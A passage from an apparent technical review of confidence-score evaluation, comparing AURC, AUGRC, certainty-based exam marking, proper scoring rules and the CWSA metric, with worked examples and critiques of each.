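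The formula can also be interpreted using two randomly drawn answers. The more confident of the two is wrong if both are wrong, or if only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. This happens with probability $(1-\text{acc})^2 + 2(1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc})$, which is twice AUGRC. For Models A and B, this probability is 0.2. Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the probability itself and leave out the factor of two, though AUGRC can't exceed one half.

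A change to Model B shows how AURC violates monotonicity. Suppose Model B also got the answer it gave with confidence 0.85 wrong. Its accuracy would fall to 0.7 and its failure AUROC to 0.43, both worse than Model A's. Its AURC would still be better than Model A's (0.259 versus 0.303), but its AUGRC would be worse (0.18 versus 0.11).

### Thirteen confidence scores on six data sets

To test whether the choice of area matters, Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores by both measures on the six families of data in FD-Shifts. They drew 500 bootstrap samples from each test set, each the same size as the original and drawn at random with replacement, then ranked the scores on each sample and averaged the ranks. The top three scores differed between the two measures on five of the six families. Significance tests indicated that the ranking under each measure was fairly stable across samples,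 so chance in the test data is unlikely to explain the differences.

However, part of the change comes from tuning. The main comparison chose two training settings separately for each measure, so AURC and AUGRC sometimes ranked different versions of a method. Another table in the paper ranks the same trained versions by both measures on the original test sets. The same three methods lead under both measures on four of the six data sets. Lower ranks still differ considerably between the two measures.

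One of the biggest changes in rank is on CIFAR-10, where DeepGamblers moved from eighth by AURC to third by AUGRC. This method trains a network with an extra output for abstaining and uses that output as its confidence score. A score based on Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how spread out the average prediction is, went from fifth to seventh. In the case that Traub and colleagues examine closely, DeepGamblers had better accuracy and failure AUROC than the dropout method but a worse AURC.

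They traced this to a few images. Four of DeepGamblers' 446 errors, all among its most confident 27% of answers, produced the first four peaks in its selective risk curve. Both methods made their most confident errors on images that are hard to label or are mislabeled in the data set, so the network may have been right in at least some of these cases.

A rough calculation shows how so few images can matter. With 446 errors in 10,000 answers, a perfect ranking has an AURC of about 0.0010. Moving one error to the top of that ranking would nearly double the AURC but raise the AUGRC by only about a tenth.

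### Is the weight on confident errors a flaw?

The CIFAR-10 case is good evidence that AURC is fragile when labels are noisy. It is weaker evidence that the weights are wrong, since someone could have checked the labels of the four most confident errors in minutes.

Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2025) make a different complaint in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, that AURC puts "extremely large" weights on very confident answers, whose relative ranking they consider mostly not very meaningful. The original AURC paper has some evidence against this. Geifman and colleagues tracked the excess AURC of the 5,000 most confident CIFAR-100 answers during training. It improved almost steadily until around epoch 130, then worsened almost steadily until the finished network was one of the worst. Noise alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Their method for improving confidence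 scores relies on it, using earlier snapshots of the network to rank the easy images.

Whether the top of the ranking matters to a user depends on the coverages they use. An error at the 99th percentile of confidence has a weight of 4.61, exactly half of which comes from coverages between 1% and 10%. Those coverages are irrelevant to an operator who will never reject more than half of the inputs. In *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection*, Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023) regard such operators as the normal case and count excess area only from the point where coverage equals accuracy up to full coverage.

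On ImageNet this removed most of the differences between models. The image classifiers ViT and SwinTran had an excess AURC of 0.025 and 0.041, but over the restricted range their excess areas were 0.0065 and 0.0065, equal to two significant figures. Ao and colleagues also report selective accuracy at the start of that range, which they call the Trust Index. For Models A and B this is coverage 0.8, where Model A has a selective accuracy of 0.875 and Model B 0.75, the reverse of their order by AURC. (They say a perfectly calibrated model would have no errors there, but that actually requires a perfect ranking.)

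Low coverage does matter to some users, though, such as those who want a language model to answer only when it is almost sure. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* defends AURC's heavy weights because a very confident answer is likely to stay accepted as the threshold rises, while an unconfident one drops out early.

But a safety argument for AURC needs more than this, because its weights come from dividing by coverage rather than from an estimate of harm. AURC is the expected selective risk for a user whose coverage is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and few hospitals operate this way. For a user with a fixed threshold, all accepted errors are equally silent, and rejected errors should have no weight. If people check an answer less carefully when the system states 99% than when it states 80%, a more confident error may do more harm. In that case, the weight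 should depend on the stated confidence rather than the answer's rank.

AUGRC does not help a cautious user choose between the models either. At a threshold of 0.90, one in three of Model A's answers is wrong and none of Model B's are, but both models have the same AUGRC.

The charge that AURC breaks monotonicity is also somewhat circular. Correcting an error always lowers AURC, and so does moving an error below a right answer. AURC fails the requirement only because Traub and colleagues measure ranking quality by failure AUROC, which treats every wrongly ordered pair alike. Anyone who believes that errors at the top matter more will not accept that Models A and B have equally good rankings. So monotonicity, in this form, can't be used to decide how much weight the top of the ranking should get.

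The two sides differ less in practice than this suggests. Traub and colleagues recommend AUGRC for developing and comparing methods, and selective risk at a chosen threshold for applications. They also suggest a partial AUGRC when some range of coverage is known to be irrelevant. An operator who knows roughly what coverage to expect can use selective risk at that coverage instead of either full area.

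### One score or two

AURC and AUGRC both combine the classifier's accuracy with the quality of its confidence score. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, prefer to measure these separately. Their example is an ensemble, which averages several networks and is usually more accurate than any one of them. Its risk-coverage curve therefore tends to be lower even if its confidence score is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and a reader may wrongly attribute the improvement to the score. They compared nine confidence scores on six medical data sets using failure AUROC and the share of wrong answers accepted when the threshold accepts 80% of right ones. No score consistently beat the softmax baseline.

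Relative AURC serves the same purpose. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) uses it for identifying a molecule from its mass spectrum by choosing among candidates from a database. The paper's best simple network ranked the right molecule first only 13.1% of the time. At that accuracy, even a perfect confidence score would have an AURC of about 0.60, so it is hard to judge a confidence score from its raw AURC. A score based on uncertainty about which candidate is correct had a relative AURC of 0.347. The top candidate's probability, which takes much less computation, had a relative AURC of 0.366. Scores based on uncertainty about the molecule's predicted features were above 0.9, barely better than random.

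Traub and colleagues argue that evaluating the classifier and its confidence scores separately misses part of what a confidence method does. They follow Jaeger and colleagues, who want a single standard score because some confidence methods, such as DeepGamblers, also change the classifier, which can distort a comparison based on failure AUROC alone. Users want fewer silent failures and don't care whether the classifier avoided an error or the confidence score caught it.

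That is a good reason to look at both accuracy and failure AUROC, but not necessarily to merge them. Together they determine AUGRC completely, so AUGRC adds no information to a paper that reports both. It only weights one against the other. When accuracy and AUROC are both 90%, raising accuracy by one percentage point improves AUGRC about as much as raising AUROC by two points. At 95% accuracy and the same AUROC, it improves AUGRC about as much as three points of AUROC. This weighting follows from averaging silent failures evenly over all coverages, and many other weightings would also satisfy monotonicity. Picking a single winner requires some such weighting, but the two separate numbers are more useful for understanding why a method won.

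*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of selective prediction for rare diseases, points out that AUGRC ranks systems of equal accuracy in exactly the same order as failure AUROC. This applies whenever two confidence scores belong to the same classifier. The study therefore doesn't treat AUGRC as an independent check, and reports AUROC next to the results at a chosen operating point. Other work, such as *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), reports both AURC and AUGRC. AURC can't be computed from accuracy and AUROC alone, so it adds information about errors at the top of the confidence ranking.

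Any measure based on confidence ranks also requires more labels. To find out which of two classifiers is more accurate, an evaluator can ignore every input on which they give the same answer. Under AUGRC, such an input can change which classifier scores better, because one may have been more confident in the shared error than the other. In 108 comparisons on nine data sets, Kuboyama found that labels for the inputs on which the classifiers disagreed were always enough to determine which was more accurate, but never enough to determine which had the better AUGRC. Even when the labels to read were chosen with hindsight, an AUGRC comparison required 56% to 57% of the labels on average.

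### AURC as a training objective

If AURC is a weighted error rate, one can train a model to reduce it. Earlier work trained confidence scores on a lower bound of AURC, which was believed to be easier to optimize. Zhou and colleagues showed that the bound is unnecessary, because computing the weights only requires sorting the answers by confidence. They fine-tuned classifiers on AURC directly.

*Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, which has the same first author, changes the weights to improve calibration. Its loss weights answers as AURC does up to a chosen confidence threshold, then gives every answer above the threshold the same weight. With the threshold at the 80th percentile, for example, the weight stops growing at about 2.0. The paper reports results competitive with other calibration losses.

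For language models, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* keeps the unlimited weights. Its method, RLSR, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and becomes more likely to give the kinds that earn higher rewards. AURC alone would penalize wrong answers but give right ones nothing, so RLSR adds the AURC weight to the reward for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. The model states its own confidence, and the algorithm ranks the 1,536 answers in each training batch against one another. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, after training with three different rewards on questions that require combining several facts.

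| Reward | AURC | Accuracy at 10% coverage | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.56 |
| Correctness and calibration | 0.51 | 53.5% | 0.05 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 66.0% | 0.24 |

RLSR gave the best ranking, and the calibration reward gave by far the best calibration, consistent with the earlier point that one doesn't guarantee the other. RLSR's gain also held at 50% coverage, where accuracy was 57.2% with RLSR and 50.4% with the calibration reward, so the heavy weights at the top did not harm the middle of the ranking.

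The models were then tested on a medical exam they had not been trained on, with thresholds that should have kept accuracy at 75% or more. The model trained on correctness alone couldn't reach 75% at any threshold. The model trained with the calibration reward answered 18 of the 1,273 questions (1.4%) and got 13 of those right (72.2%). The model trained with RLSR answered 38 (3.0%) and got 30 right (78.9%). These are too few answers to establish a difference in accuracy. The paper acknowledges that a better AURC does not guarantee more coverage at any particular level of risk, and suggests that developers who know their target risk should train for coverage at that level instead.

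## Marks for certainty in examinations and proper scoring rules

AURC and AUGRC weight an error only by its place in the confidence ranking. Examiners who wanted to tell knowledge from lucky guesses asked students how sure they were of each answer and made the mark depend on the stated confidence itself.

### Early experiments

Hevner and Soderquist tried marking students on their certainty in true-or-false tests in the 1930s. *The Use of Confidence Testing in Objective Tests* (Echternacht, 1971) traces the methods that developed from Hevner's over the next 40 years.

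Most researchers judged these methods by reliability, which is how consistently a test measures whatever it measures. One check is to split a test in two and see how well students' scores on one half predict their scores on the other. Ebel reported in 1965 that weighting answers by confidence gave higher reliability. Coombs, Milholland and Womer had found the same in 1956 with a related method, in which students crossed out the options they thought were wrong. But Hambleton, Roberts and Traub in 1970, and Jacobs and Koehler in 1971, reported lower reliability.

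Reliability may also be higher partly because the scores measure boldness. Overconfidence is only weakly related to how well people do on a test, and people who are overconfident on one kind of task tend to be overconfident on others. A student who likes to take risks will take them on both halves of an examination, which can make the two scores agree more closely.

### Adding and subtracting confidence

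The simplest rule adds the stated confidence to the total if the answer is right and subtracts it if the answer is wrong. Gannon and Sannito (1968), in *Discrimination Weighting on a Multiple Choice Exam*, marked an examination this way and found that students' ranks hardly changed from those based on the number of right answers. They saw this as an advantage because students could choose their own weights without a big change in class rank.

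The trouble is that students do better by exaggerating. Let $p$ be the probability, in the student's own opinion, that an answer is right, and let $c$ be the confidence the student states, from 0 to 1. The expected mark is

$$pc - (1-p)c = (2p-1)c.$$

If $p$ is above one half, the expected mark grows with $c$, so a student who is 51% sure should claim to be certain. If $p$ is below one half, the student should state zero. Under this rule Model A gets 4.66 marks and Model B gets 4.64, but each would get 6 by claiming certainty on all ten answers.

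Between 1961 and 1965, van Naerssen in the Netherlands, de Finetti in Italy, Toda in Japan and Roby in the United States independently worked out scoring rules that give people the highest expected score when they report their true beliefs. De Finetti applied the idea to examinations in 1965. He wrote that "partial knowledge exists" and thought examiners could and should detect it. For example, a student who can rule out three of five options knows more than one who can rule out none, even if both then guess wrong.

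Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, turned this into a general requirement that students at any level of knowledge should get the highest expected score if, and only if, they report honest probabilities. They worked out which scoring rules meet the requirement for questions with two possible answers, and gave a method for producing almost unlimited numbers of them.

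### Certainty-based marking

The best-known scheme of this kind in teaching uses only three levels of certainty. Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, describes its introduction for medical students at University College London in the 1990s. The table gives the marks at each level and the expected mark for an answer with probability $p$ of being right.

| Level of certainty | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Expected mark |
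|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $p$ |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | $2p - 2(1-p) = 4p - 2$ |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | $3p - 6(1-p) = 9p - 6$ |

Level 2 has a higher expected mark than level 1 when $4p - 2 > p$, which means $p > 2/3$. Level 3 has a higher expected mark than level 2 when $9p - 6 > 4p - 2$, which means $p > 0.8$. The odds give the same thresholds. For example, moving from level 2 to level 3 gains one mark if the answer is right and loses four if it is wrong, so it raises the expected mark only if the odds of being right are better than 4 to 1. A blank answer and a wrong answer at level 1 both earn zero, so a student cannot lose marks by guessing at level 1.

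Small changes to the penalties can spoil this. Another published scheme kept the marks of 1, 2 and 3 but set the penalties at −1, −2 and −3, which makes it a three-step version of the linear rule. Gardner-Medwin shows in *Confidence-Based Marking* that students should then either claim the highest level or leave the question blank. Students who followed a teacher's advice and used the lower levels when unsure would score less than classmates who were overconfident or had worked out the best strategy.

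Other penalties also work. For questions with more than two options, where even a student's preferred answer may be less than 50% likely to be correct, Gardner-Medwin tried penalties of 0, −1 and −4, which put the thresholds at 1/2 and 3/4. But in over 10,000 answers, the certainty levels that fairly inexperienced users chose fitted the original penalties better. *Using certainty-based marking*, a guide from the widely used teaching platform Moodle, also describes the original scheme.

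If Models A and B choose the best level for each of their stated confidences, Model A gets 11 marks out of 30 and Model B gets 13. Model A loses six marks on its error at 0.99, while Model B loses two on each of its errors. At a confidence of exactly 0.80, levels 2 and 3 have the same expected mark, and the ranking depends on which one the models choose. If they choose level 3 instead of level 2, Model A gets 12 marks and Model B gets 9.

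### What happened in examinations

Students seem to learn the scheme quickly. In Gardner-Medwin's first data, from 107 practice sessions, 56% of answers at level 1 were right, 71% at level 2 and 83% at level 3. Each figure falls in the range where that level is the best choice.

Results can differ when certainty levels are defined by words, without marks attached. *Certainty and safe consequence responses provide additional information* (Tweed, Stein and colleagues, 2017) studied 330 medical students in a graded examination. The highest level meant that the student was certain and had no need to consult a colleague or a reference, yet only 74% of answers at that level were right, compared with 58% at moderate certainty and 46% at low certainty. Under the UCL marks, these students would have scored higher by using level 2 for the answers they were "certain" of.

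Tweed and colleagues also had clinicians judge how unsafe each wrong option would be in practice. In every group except the lowest scorers, wrong answers were more likely to be unsafe when students were highly certain of them. This somewhat supports penalizing confident errors more heavily on grounds of harm.

For reliability, the main evidence comes from 17 medical examinations at UCL, each with 250 to 300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 students. Gardner-Medwin (2006), in *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking*, compared scores on odd-numbered and even-numbered questions:

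| Score on one half | Score it predicts on the other half | Correlation, all students | Correlation, bottom third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number right | Number right | 0.814 | 0.428 |
| Certainty-based | Certainty-based | 0.859 | 0.560 |
| Certainty-based | Number right | 0.829 | 0.460 |

The second row could partly reflect stable differences in boldness, or in skill at judging one's own knowledge. The third row is better evidence, because boldness doesn't affect the number of right answers. By that test, certainty-based marks still carry more information about what students know, but the third row's gain over the first is only 0.015, a third of the second row's gain.

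A common worry is that the scheme favors men, who may be more willing to take risks. In the first UCL data, men used level 3 for 58% of their answers and women for 31%. But the men also got more answers right, and at each level men and women got nearly equal percentages right (82% for men and 85% for women at level 3). In a later comparison of 331 students, Gardner-Medwin found no significant difference between men and women, although students were more cautious in examinations than when practicing.

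Individual students can still lose marks through caution, so their unadjusted marks reflect caution as well as knowledge. Before comparing the halves of the 17 examinations, Gardner-Medwin raised the scores of students whose confidence levels didn't match their accuracy. Underconfidence led to adjustments of more than 2% on 18% of papers, and overconfidence did so on 3.1%.

The marks also look low even when the result is decent. Students who get 80% of answers right typically earn only half of the maximum (Gardner-Medwin, 2013, *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores*). A student who is right 80% of the time and uses one certainty level throughout can average at most 1.2 marks out of 3, or 40%, so the other 10 percentage points come from telling reliable answers from doubtful ones.

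His remedy is to report accuracy plus a small bonus. The bonus is one tenth of the difference between the student's average mark and the average they would have got by using a single suitable level throughout. Model A, with 11 marks, would drop from 80% to 79%, and Model B, with 13, would rise from 80% to 81%. In the UCL examinations, this score raised the correlation between halves from 0.80 to 0.86. Gardner-Medwin puts the gain in predictive power at 57%, equivalent to adding 57% more questions.

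Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj (2022), in *The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking*, used the bonus version in a practice examination in Ljubljana. The average score was nearly the same with the bonus (80.4%) as without it (79.8%), but many students' rankings changed. In a questionnaire, 94% of students called the scheme useful and 78% called it fair. The most common complaint in the written comments was that someone with fewer right answers could get a better grade.

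There is less evidence that certainty-based marking helps students learn more. *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation* (Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues, 2019) tested 389 students in the Netherlands and found no effect on examination scores. Each student had used the scheme in only one of 13 practice modules, and only five or six examination questions covered each module's topic, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Of the 159 students who answered a survey, 43% wanted more certainty-based marking and 33% did not.

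### Proper scoring rules

Three levels are easy to remember, but confidences of 0.81 and 0.99 fall in the same level. A machine-learning model can output any number between 0 and 1, so the score can use the whole range.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a worse one. The UCL scheme is proper but not strictly proper, because all probabilities within a band lead to the same choice. Accuracy is trivially proper, because the stated confidence doesn't affect it.

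There is a simple recipe for strictly proper rules. Let $f(c)$ be the mark for a right answer given with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the mark for a wrong one. Choose any smooth $f$ that rises steadily, and make $g$ fall at the rate

$$g'(c) = -\frac{c}{1-c}\,f'(c).$$

The extra penalty for a small increase in confidence is then the extra reward multiplied by the odds of being right, just as with the steps between levels at UCL. When the true probability is $p$, the expected mark changes with $c$ at the rate

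$$p f'(c) + (1-p)g'(c) = f'(c)\,\frac{p-c}{1-c},$$

which is positive below $p$ and negative above it. The expected mark therefore peaks at $c = p$.

Glenn Brier proposed the most familiar rule in 1950 for weather forecasts. Let $y_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2.$$

It follows from the recipe with $f(c) = -(1-c)^2$, but we can also prove directly that it is strictly proper. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

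$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster has no control over the second term, and the first is zero only when $c = p$.

Choosing $f(c) = \ln c$ gives the log score, or, with the sign reversed, the log loss:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[y_i \ln c_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\big].$$

The UCL marks roughly follow this rule. For true-or-false questions, Gardner-Medwin shows that the six possible marks, from −6 to 3, lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the probability given to the correct option.

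### Two proper rules, two winners

The table compares four scores for Models A and B. The last column is for an imaginary model that also gets eight of ten answers right but gives every answer a confidence of 0.80.

| Score | Better if | Model A | Model B | 0.80 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule, total | higher | 4.66 | 4.64 | 4.80 |
| Certainty-based marks, total | higher | 11 | 13 | 12 |
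| Brier score | lower | 0.179 | 0.181 | 0.160 |
| Log loss | lower | 0.753 | 0.522 | 0.500 |

Model A is slightly better by the Brier score and much worse by log loss, although both rules are strictly proper. To see why, multiply out the Brier score:

$$n \times \text{Brier} = \sum_i c_i^2 \;-\; 2\sum_{\text{right}} c_i \;+\; \text{number right}.$$

The two models have the same set of confidences and the same number of right answers, so only the middle term can differ. The confidences on right answers add up to 6.20 for Model A and 6.19 for Model B. These sums are close because Model A's errors, at 0.99 and 0.55, have nearly the same total confidence as Model B's, at 0.80 and 0.75. When the confidences are fixed, the linear total depends on the same sum, so it ranks the models the same way. Its fault is that it can reward reporting a confidence that differs from the true probability of being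 right.

The Brier penalty for a single answer is at most 1, but log loss has no upper limit. Model A's error at 0.99 confidence receives a Brier penalty of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.61, which is 61% of the model's total log loss. If the model had given that answer 0.999 confidence, its average log loss would rise to 0.983, but its average Brier score only to 0.181.

A single wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 makes the log loss infinite. This can happen when softmax outputs round to 1. Evaluators therefore need to cap the confidences, and if there are a few very confident errors, the result will depend on the cap. The noisy labels that distort AURC are at least as much of a problem for log loss.

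### Confidence in a wrong answer

Both scores, as used here, measure only how well the confidence matches whether the answer is correct. *Methods of self-assessment of confidence for secondary school maths students* (2023) points out that a score for confidence alone gives full marks to a wrong answer if the student reports that it is definitely wrong. Similarly, a model that got every answer wrong and always stated zero confidence would have a perfect Brier score.

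One solution is to add a separate mark for being right. Another is to ask for a probability for every option, so that any probability the model takes from its own answer must go to another. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) uses the second approach to test 31 language models on 1,000 questions from each of three multiple-choice benchmarks. It compares several marking schemes from education, including a penalty for wrong answers, with plain accuracy. Ranking the models by Brier score changed their order more than rewording the question prompt did.

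*Check The Scoreboard* reports that certainty-based marks ranked the models much as accuracy did. It also reports that all the models stated high confidence on the two easier benchmarks, which probably explains the similar rankings. A model with accuracy $a$ that always chooses level 3 averages $9a - 6$ marks, so the marks rank such models in exactly the same order as accuracy does.

### Do users need probabilities?

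Traub and colleagues reject proper scoring rules as measures of selective prediction because these rules combine calibration with ranking and require probabilities. The two share-price classifiers from the first section illustrate the first problem. The first classifier, which always states 0.95, has a Brier score of 0.0475. The second, which states 0.6 when right and 0.4 when wrong, scores 0.16, more than three times as bad, although it ranks its forecasts perfectly.

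The Brier score splits into parts that show what went wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration error} + \text{variance of outcomes} - \text{resolution}.$$

Resolution measures how much the share of right answers varies between groups of answers with different confidences. For the second classifier it is 0.24, which cancels the variance of outcomes, so all of the 0.16 is calibration error. Mapping 0.6 to 1 and 0.4 to 0 would remove it. The first classifier has neither calibration error nor resolution, so recalibration can't improve it. Someone choosing between confidence scores should look at calibration error and resolution separately, because the total doesn't show which scores recalibration can improve.

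The requirement for probabilities also excludes scores such as the Mahalanobis distance or the confidence margin, unless someone first converts them with labeled data.

But many users do act on probabilities. Suppose a hospital assigns a loss of $t$ to accepting a wrong answer and $1-t$ to withholding a right one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected loss is $(1-p)t$ for accepting it and $p(1-t)$ for withholding it, so the hospital should accept when $p > t$. If it uses the stated confidence as $p$, bad calibration leads it to accept the wrong set of answers even when the ranking is perfect, and bad ranking increases its expected loss even when calibration is good.

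The Brier score is twice the average cost to such users if their values of $t$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a wrong answer, the users with $t$ below $c$ accept it, and for a right answer those with $t$ above $c$ withhold it, so the average costs are

$$\int_0^c t\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}c^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \int_c^1 (1-t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-c)^2.$$

Log loss is the same calculation with users weighted by $1/(t(1-t))$, which gives far more weight to users with $t$ close to 0 or 1. Model A scores so badly on log loss because of the users who care almost only about avoiding wrong answers, yet accept its error at 0.99 confidence.

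At $t = 0.90$ the average cost per answer is 0.15 with Model A and 0.05 with Model B. At $t = 0.60$ it is 0.06 with Model A and 0.16 with Model B. The nearly equal Brier scores don't show these large differences in opposite directions. A hospital that knows its own costs can calculate the average cost at its own $t$, without averaging over other users' values of $t$.

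## Confidence-Weighted Selective Accuracy

An operator with a fixed threshold can evaluate a system by selective accuracy, which weights all accepted answers equally. At a threshold of 0.90, an error made with a confidence of 0.99 lowers selective accuracy as much as one made with a confidence of 0.91.

In 2025, Shahnazari and colleagues proposed confidence-weighted selective accuracy (CWSA), which is meant to reward confident correct answers and penalize confident errors at whatever threshold the operator has chosen. They were motivated partly by problems they saw with AUROC and failure rates. They also object that ECE can mask miscalibration at particular thresholds, and that AURC loses the detail at each threshold by combining them all.

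### The formula

With $c_i$ and $y_i$ as in the Brier score, each accepted answer gets a weight

$$w_i = \frac{c_i - \tau}{1 - \tau},$$

which rises from 0 at the threshold to 1 at complete certainty. At a threshold of 0.80, for example, an answer with a confidence of 0.82 has a weight of 0.1, and one with a confidence of 0.95 has a weight of 0.75. If the system accepts $m$ answers, the two versions of the score are

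$$\text{CWSA}(\tau) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{accepted}} w_i\,(2y_i - 1), \qquad \text{CWSA+}(\tau) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{accepted}} w_i\,y_i.$$

CWSA adds the weight of each correct answer and subtracts the weight of each wrong one, so the score lies between −1 and 1. CWSA+ counts wrong answers as zero, so it lies between 0 and 1. Both scores are zero if the system accepts no answers.

| Threshold | Selective risk, A | Selective risk, B | CWSA, A | CWSA, B | CWSA+, A | CWSA+, B |
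|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.332 | 0.328 | 0.440 | 0.438 |
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.173 | 0.427 | 0.333 | 0.460 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.133 | 0.467 | 0.167 | 0.467 |

At a threshold of 0.50, Models A and B nearly tie, for the same reason their Brier scores did. At 0.90, CWSA clearly separates them and ranks them correctly. Model A leads at every threshold up to 0.56, and Model B leads above that. If an evaluator reports CWSA at only one threshold, that choice determines which model scores higher, so it has to be based on how people will use the system.

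In the middle row, where the threshold is 0.75, Model B makes two errors in six answers and Model A makes only one, yet Model B has a much better CWSA. Model B's errors have confidences of 0.80 and 0.75, so their weights are 0.2 and 0. The error at 0.75 carries no penalty, although an operator using that threshold would act on it as on any other accepted answer.

### The axioms

Shahnazari and colleagues list five axioms that their scores are meant to satisfy. Two of them hold. Under "abstention consistency", an answer below the threshold contributes nothing, whether right or wrong. Under "normalization", CWSA+ stays between 0 and 1, and reaches 1 only if every accepted answer is right and fully confident. A third axiom, that more confident errors should be penalized more, holds for CWSA but not for CWSA+, which does not penalize errors at any confidence.

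CWSA satisfies monotonicity: of two accepted right answers, the more confident one adds more to the score. But this property doesn't cover answers that cross the threshold. Model B's third answer is right and has a confidence of 0.90, so at a threshold of 0.90 its weight is zero, but it still counts in $m$. Lowering that confidence to 0.89 would make Model B abstain and raise its CWSA from 0.467 to 0.700, even though the answer is right.

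The last axiom, "calibration responsiveness", says that if two models give identical answers, the better calibrated one should score higher in expectation. This is false under the usual meaning of calibration. Suppose two models give the same answers, 80% of which are right, but one always has a confidence of 0.80 and the other 1.00. At a threshold of 0.50, the calibrated model has a CWSA of 0.36 and the overconfident one 0.60. Shahnazari and colleagues explain "more calibrated" as higher confidence on right answers and lower confidence on wrong ones, which describes how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The axiom can fail in that sense too, since Model B's score would fall if the confidence of its third answer rose from 0.89 to 0.90.

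### Rewards for overclaiming

An answer that has probability $p$ of being right, and that the model gives with confidence $c$ above the threshold, has an expected credit of

$$p\,w - (1-p)\,w = \frac{c-\tau}{1-\tau}\,(2p - 1).$$

This is the same linear examination rule, with its zero point raised to the threshold. Whenever $p$ is above one half, a confidence of 1 gives the highest expected score. CWSA is therefore not proper by the definition in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005).

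The threshold makes the consequences worse. An operator who sets it at 0.90 presumably wants answers that are at least 90% likely to be right. A calibrated model with 60% confidence in every answer would always abstain and score zero. If it reported 100% confidence instead, it would answer everything, get 40% wrong, and have an expected CWSA of 0.2 at every threshold.

The rescaling $\varphi(c) = 0.9 + c/10$ from the first section could improve Model A's score in the same way. It pushes all ten of the model's confidences above 0.95 and, at a threshold of 0.90, raises its CWSA from −0.133 to 0.466. Unlike AUROC, CWSA depends on the scale of the confidences, but here inflating them increases the score.

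Shahnazari and colleagues suggest that their measures could also serve as training objectives. That training would reward a model for reporting certainty in any prediction more likely to be right than wrong.

Under CWSA+ the incentive is stronger, because the expected credit, $pw$, grows with confidence even when the answer is unlikely to be right. *VB* (2026), a benchmark about what is visible in images, also credits a right answer with its stated confidence and gives a wrong one zero, but it gives 0.25 for abstaining. Even so, if one of the two possible labels must be right, a model that guesses at random with full confidence still gets 0.5 on average, twice the credit for abstaining.

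Dividing by the number of accepted answers creates another way to game CWSA. A model can maximize its expected score by claiming certainty on the one answer it is most sure of and abstaining on everything else. Selective accuracy has the same weakness. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) notes that a model that almost always abstains could do very well on it, and so also reports raw accuracy, which divides the number of correct answers by the total number of questions, counting abstentions as failures.

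### The experiments

Shahnazari and colleagues tested CWSA on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and on five simulated models with 1,000 cases each. They conclude that CWSA has a "clear and non-overlapping advantage" over selective accuracy, ECE and AURC.

The simulated models at the extremes get sensible scores. A perfect model that is always certain scores 1 on both measures. An underconfident model that is right more than 94% of the time gets a CWSA of only 0.03 at a threshold of 0.50, because its low confidences give its correct predictions little weight. A model that guesses among three classes and assigns random confidences gets −0.11 at the same threshold.

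The most important comparison is between a "calibrated" model, which has high confidence on right answers and moderately low confidence on wrong ones, and an "overconfident" model, which has confidence between 0.9 and 1.0 on all answers. The table gives the printed results.

| Threshold | Selective accuracy, calibrated | Selective accuracy, overconfident | CWSA, calibrated | CWSA, overconfident | CWSA+, calibrated | CWSA+, overconfident |
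|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.731 | 0.797 | 0.746 | 0.849 |
| 0.60 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.672 | 0.774 | 0.716 | 0.824 |
| 0.70 | 0.969 | 0.943 | 0.592 | 0.758 | 0.686 | 0.806 |
| 0.80 | 0.976 | 0.943 | 0.483 | 0.653 | 0.651 | 0.695 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.943 | 0.320 | 0.494 | 0.606 | 0.526 |
| 0.95 | 0.992 | 0.948 | 0.159 | 0.157 | 0.556 | 0.480 |
| 0.99 | 1.000 | 0.957 | 0.029 | 0.043 | 0.507 | 0.475 |

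CWSA is meant to expose the overconfident model, but it scores that model above the calibrated one at six of the seven thresholds. AURC, which Shahnazari and colleagues want to improve on, ranks the two models correctly, at 0.002 for the calibrated model and 0.054 for the overconfident one. The overconfident model's AURC is close to its overall error rate of 0.057, which is the AURC a random ranking would give.

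The labels are part of the problem. The "overconfident" model has an average confidence of about 95% and an accuracy of 94.3%, so it is barely overconfident, and its ECE is 0.0069. The "calibrated" model has an ECE of 0.13. The first model's flaw is that its confidence scores don't indicate which of its answers are wrong.

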